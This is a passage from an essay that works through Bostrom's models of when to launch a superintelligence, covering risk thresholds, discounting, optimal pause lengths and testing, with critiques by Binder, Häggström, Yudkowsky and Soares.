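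These thresholds assume that everyone shares the benefits. Suppose that only a tenth of people got the new medicine and the rest still had 40 years. Success would then bring an average of 176 years, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 77%. Nine in ten people would also have risked their lives without gaining anything, which the average doesn't show.

Failure could also be worse than death. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader worried about a superintelligence that obeys a few powerful people who keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If one failure in ten made lives as bad as a successful launch would make them good, *h* would be 0.10 and the highest worthwhile risk would be about 88%. Bostrom points out that treating failure as death could also overstate the harm, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

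### What waiting buys and costs

Few people would propose launching at a 97% risk if waiting could make the launch safer, but some of the people the launch might save will die during the wait. At a yearly death rate of 1/40, about 22% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, because e^(−10/40) is 0.78. If a launch today has a 50% chance of success, the delay is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above 0.50/0.78, or about 64%. Counting the years people live while they wait lowers this threshold only to 63%.

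Bostrom's timing model generalises this example. The risk of failure starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it at a steady rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105. A person's expected years of life if the launch takes place at time *t* are

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the years they would then live.

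To find the best launch date, we can compare the gains and losses from waiting slightly longer when the risk has fallen to *p*. People die at a rate of *m*₀, and each of them loses a 1 − *p* chance of living another 1/*m*₁ years. Meanwhile the risk falls at a rate of *rp*, and the survivors enjoy the extra time. The gains and losses balance when *rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*), so the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

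*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting only loses lives.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | 14 years |
| 3% | 44% | None | 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

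The last column shows why both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If research barely reduces the risk, people who wait will die without making the launch much safer for anyone else. If research reduces it very quickly, the launch is soon safe enough. The wait is longest between these extremes, when safety improves slowly but enough to be worth waiting for.

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 1/40 a year gives the right life expectancy, but it puts too many deaths in the early years, because most people alive today will die decades from now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population rather than the model's 2.5%. At that rate, about 8% of people would die during a ten-year delay, so the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success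 from 50% to above about 54%.

The effect on the best launch date can be large. With a death rate of 0.8% and a 10% yearly fall in risk, people should launch when the risk reaches about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, they should wait roughly a decade instead of eight months. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so long delays do become more harmful, but the first few years of waiting are less harmful than the model implies.

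### Discounting and risk aversion

People may care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount future years by 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33, and 40 count as about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as the default, instead of 35 times as much. If safety never improves, a risk above 44% is no longer worth taking.

Some LessWrong readers complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would make almost any risk worth taking. That is true in the simplest model, but discounting removes most of the difference. At 3% a year, even a billion years would count as only about 33.

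Bostrom also considers risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. In his medium case, based on studies of how people value length of life, a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good.

The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The last column gives the best delay if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

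| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if safety never improves | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 97% | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good after success | 72% | 6.7 years |
| And medium risk aversion | 61% | 8.4 years |

Discounting can also favour an earlier launch. An impatient person wants to launch soon if life after success would be far better than life now. If it would be longer but no better, he waits, because he cares less about the extra centuries and more about surviving the next few years.

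Even if success would be infinitely good, nobody should launch immediately at a risk above about 34%, assuming a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year. Above that level, waiting raises the chance of success by proportionally more than discounting and the risk of dying first reduce its value.

### Pausing late and testing first

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after companies have built a system that could become superintelligent but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then examine the system and use it to help them. He assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

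On these figures, researchers remove nearly half of the risk in the first 16 months. At 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than 12 years. The best pause is therefore short and comes after the system is built, a strategy Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away and researchers reduce the risk by 5% a year until then. People who put today's risk at 20% should pause for about nine months once the system exists, and those who put it at 50% should pause for 16 months. If the second group could build the system sooner, they should do so immediately and still pause for 16 months.

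The case for hurrying therefore depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed. Researchers would probably learn a lot from the real system, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could correct a serious mistake in time. If the starting risk were 50% and safety improved by only 5% a year throughout, the simple formula would give a wait of nearly nine years.

Bostrom also models researchers testing the system as they make it safer. People start out thinking that the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and they revise their views after each test result. A system with a 20% risk has a 20% chance of failing each test, so tests are much better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

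Testing can lead to an earlier or a later launch. In one scenario, it lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people no longer wait years for systems that keep passing the tests. In both scenarios people do better on average, as long as whoever is in charge will postpone the launch after a bad result.

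### Whose deaths count

Bostrom cites Binder's earlier model, from 2021, which leads to very different advice because Binder wanted to maximise the chance that humanity survives and achieves its potential. In this model, people who die of old age during a delay do not count as a loss, because others replace them. Waiting is dangerous only because something else might wipe out humanity first.

Let *b* be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If people wait slightly longer, humanity loses its 1 − *p* chance of success at a rate of *b*, and the chance of success rises at a rate of *rp*. The best time to launch is therefore when

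*p* = *b*/(*b* + *r*)

This is almost Bostrom's formula with the extinction rate in place of the individual death rate. The small *m*₁ disappears because Binder gives no value to the time before the launch. Binder's example uses a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and a 10% yearly fall in the risk from AI. With these numbers, humanity should wait until the risk is about 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is about 38 years instead of 9.

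Binder also noticed that better safety research could backfire. A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war might act as if *b* were 1% and launch a superintelligence once the risk fell to about 9%. If researchers published a technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8%, that government would launch immediately, although humanity would be better off waiting until the risk was near 1%.

Many of Bostrom's critics think his paper has the wrong goal. A LessWrong reader called indifference to future people "deeply sociopathic", and argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality. "Tiny" is an exaggeration if immortality means 1,400 years, because the chance would have to be above about 3% to justify the gamble, but the objection to ignoring future people does not depend on it. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting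 view as the whole truth, and was working out what it implies so that people who give it some weight can combine it with other views. In 2003 he had argued from the opposite view that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doesn't accept this defence. He points out that Bostrom chose to publish the analysis that favours speed and left the other for later, when it may be too late to matter. On LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison without its qualifications, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The comparison is easy to misuse in this way because a failed operation kills only the patient, whereas a failed launch would also kill his children and prevent anyone from being born after them.

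Somebody who gives future people only a little weight should wait much longer than the paper suggests. One LessWrong reader reran the simple timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves do best to wait eight months, when the risk is about 19%, and can expect about 1,120 years of life. Those willing to give up a tenth of those years would wait 11 years, when the risk is about 6%, and still expect about 1,008. Every delay in Bostrom's table rose to at least four years, and many to between 10 and 20.

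It is less clear how much weight people actually give to future generations. Another reader pointed out that people are having fewer children and spend little on preventing extinction. He cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it directly. But parents and grandparents make large sacrifices for their families, and the reader's calculation assumes a sacrifice of only a tenth.

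### Other ways to save the dying

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but they want to wait until people know how to do it safely. Until then, they would help the sick with biomedical research and with AI that works only on medical problems. People who can't wait could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

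It is fair to call the simple choice between launching now and never launching a false dichotomy, but most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. His timing models give surprisingly long delays for people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. If the risk starts at 99%, the best wait is about 16 years when the risk falls by 10% a year, 36 years when it falls by 1%, and 58 years when it falls by 0.1%. If safety never improves, people should never launch, because 99% is above the 97% threshold. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is rather than how to weigh the danger.

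Better medicine matters more than these delays suggest because it makes the default less deadly. In one version of Bostrom's model, medicine cuts the death rate to 1/1,400 as soon as the system exists. If the system exists now, with an initial risk of 80% that researchers reduce by 5% a year after the early burst, the better medicine lengthens the best pause from about 6 years to 18. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause is about 34 years.

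Bostrom treats a breakthrough in life extension without superintelligence as one scenario among several. One reader objected that a paper about saving the dying should have estimated how likely that is. Elsewhere in the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom noted that longevity research has been slow and that AI might speed it up before anyone builds a superintelligence, which he considers another reason to pause late. Someone who thinks ordinary biotechnology could greatly extend lives within 20 years has a much better default than Bostrom assumes, and should accept much less risk.

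Brain preservation could also reduce the number of lives lost by waiting. In the ten-year example, 22% of people die before the launch. If a successful superintelligence could later revive 30% of them, the delay would be worthwhile once the chance of success rose above about 59%, instead of 64%. Yudkowsky and Soares think preservation gives the dying better odds than superintelligence would, though they give no estimate. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve enough of the brain for revival, but very few people sign up. Unless that changes, preservation gives an individual who is willing to use it a stronger reason to wait than it gives a government counting deaths.

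### Nobody has agreed to the operation

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but Häggström says that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". Häggström would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

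When Kulveit raised a similar objection, Bostrom answered that analysing a patient's options does not take the decision away from the patient. The same analysis could help whoever ought to have the final say, whether voters or governments. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it does not show that a company may launch because the result favours launching, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it does.

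People might also want things that the calculation leaves out, such as seeing their grandchildren grow up or living in a world they understand. Häggström expects that the average person, if asked whether they would accept a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, would think the question absurd. That may partly be because healthy people don't think of ageing as a fatal disease. The healthy people in Slevin's study also demanded far better odds than the cancer patients did. But those patients were risking only their own lives, whereas a voter who approves a launch also risks the lives of people who voted against it.

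### Why the old and the young want different dates

Bostrom acknowledges that no single launch date is best for everyone. People who are old, sick or poor can expect less from life without superintelligence, so they have less to lose and should generally want it sooner, while those who are young and comfortable can wait longer.

Suppose an old man has a 10% chance of dying each year and a younger woman has a 0.5% chance. The risk of a launch starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If we put each person's own death rate into the formula, he should want to launch once the risk falls to about 48%, which takes four months, and she should want to wait until it falls to about 4%. She would wait about 24 years if her death rate stayed the same, and somewhat less in practice because it will rise as she ages.

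A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has even less reason to hurry. She already has the death rate that Bostrom expects a successful launch to give everyone. If she cares only about how long she lives, she loses nothing by waiting until ageing begins to raise her death rate, and she gains from every safety improvement made in the meantime. A launch that raises average life expectancy could therefore lower hers, much as the drug in the water supply lowered the stronger patients' chance of survival.

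Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have little time left. People in poor countries also have fewer remaining years on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. One objection is that the old have already had their share of life, and the young have a stronger claim to reach 70 than the old have to reach 1,000. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would favour a much later launch.

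He rejects it because he thinks people tire of long lives mainly because of pain, illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. This is good evidence that life doesn't lose its value at 70, though not that those patients would endanger their grandchildren to live longer.

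Concern for relatives complicates the conflict over timing. A grandmother might want superintelligence to come later for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want it sooner for hers. Bostrom suspects that these wishes roughly cancel out, but they may not if people think it worse for a child to lose 70 years of life than for an old woman to lose five.

### A year or two

Even a pause of the right length could go wrong. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to accept another, or drive research into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. One LessWrong reader replied that many items on Bostrom's list describe pauses that fail, and so don't count against a pause that works. But anyone deciding whether to call for a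 pause has to allow for the chance that it will fail.

Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He is warier of government bans, and thinks an international prohibition would be the most likely to become permanent.

Häggström worried that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to press ahead at full speed. In September 2026 Amodei instead published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for slowing AI development to gain an extra year or two. That is close to the 16-month pause in several of Bostrom's scenarios, though Bostrom wants the pause to begin when a system is ready to deploy. Amodei's extra year or two is far shorter than the 38 years in the example based on Binder's model.

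A two-year delay has to improve the chance of success only slightly to be worthwhile for people now alive. At an annual death rate of 1/40, about 5% of them would die during the delay, so a 50% chance of success would have to rise to about 53%. At today's actual death rate, a rise to about 51% would be enough. About 124 million people would still die during those two years, and some of them might have lived if an earlier launch had succeeded.

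Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is a few months ahead of its rivals, so no company could arrange such a delay alone. Rival companies would have to slow down together, and probably rival governments too.
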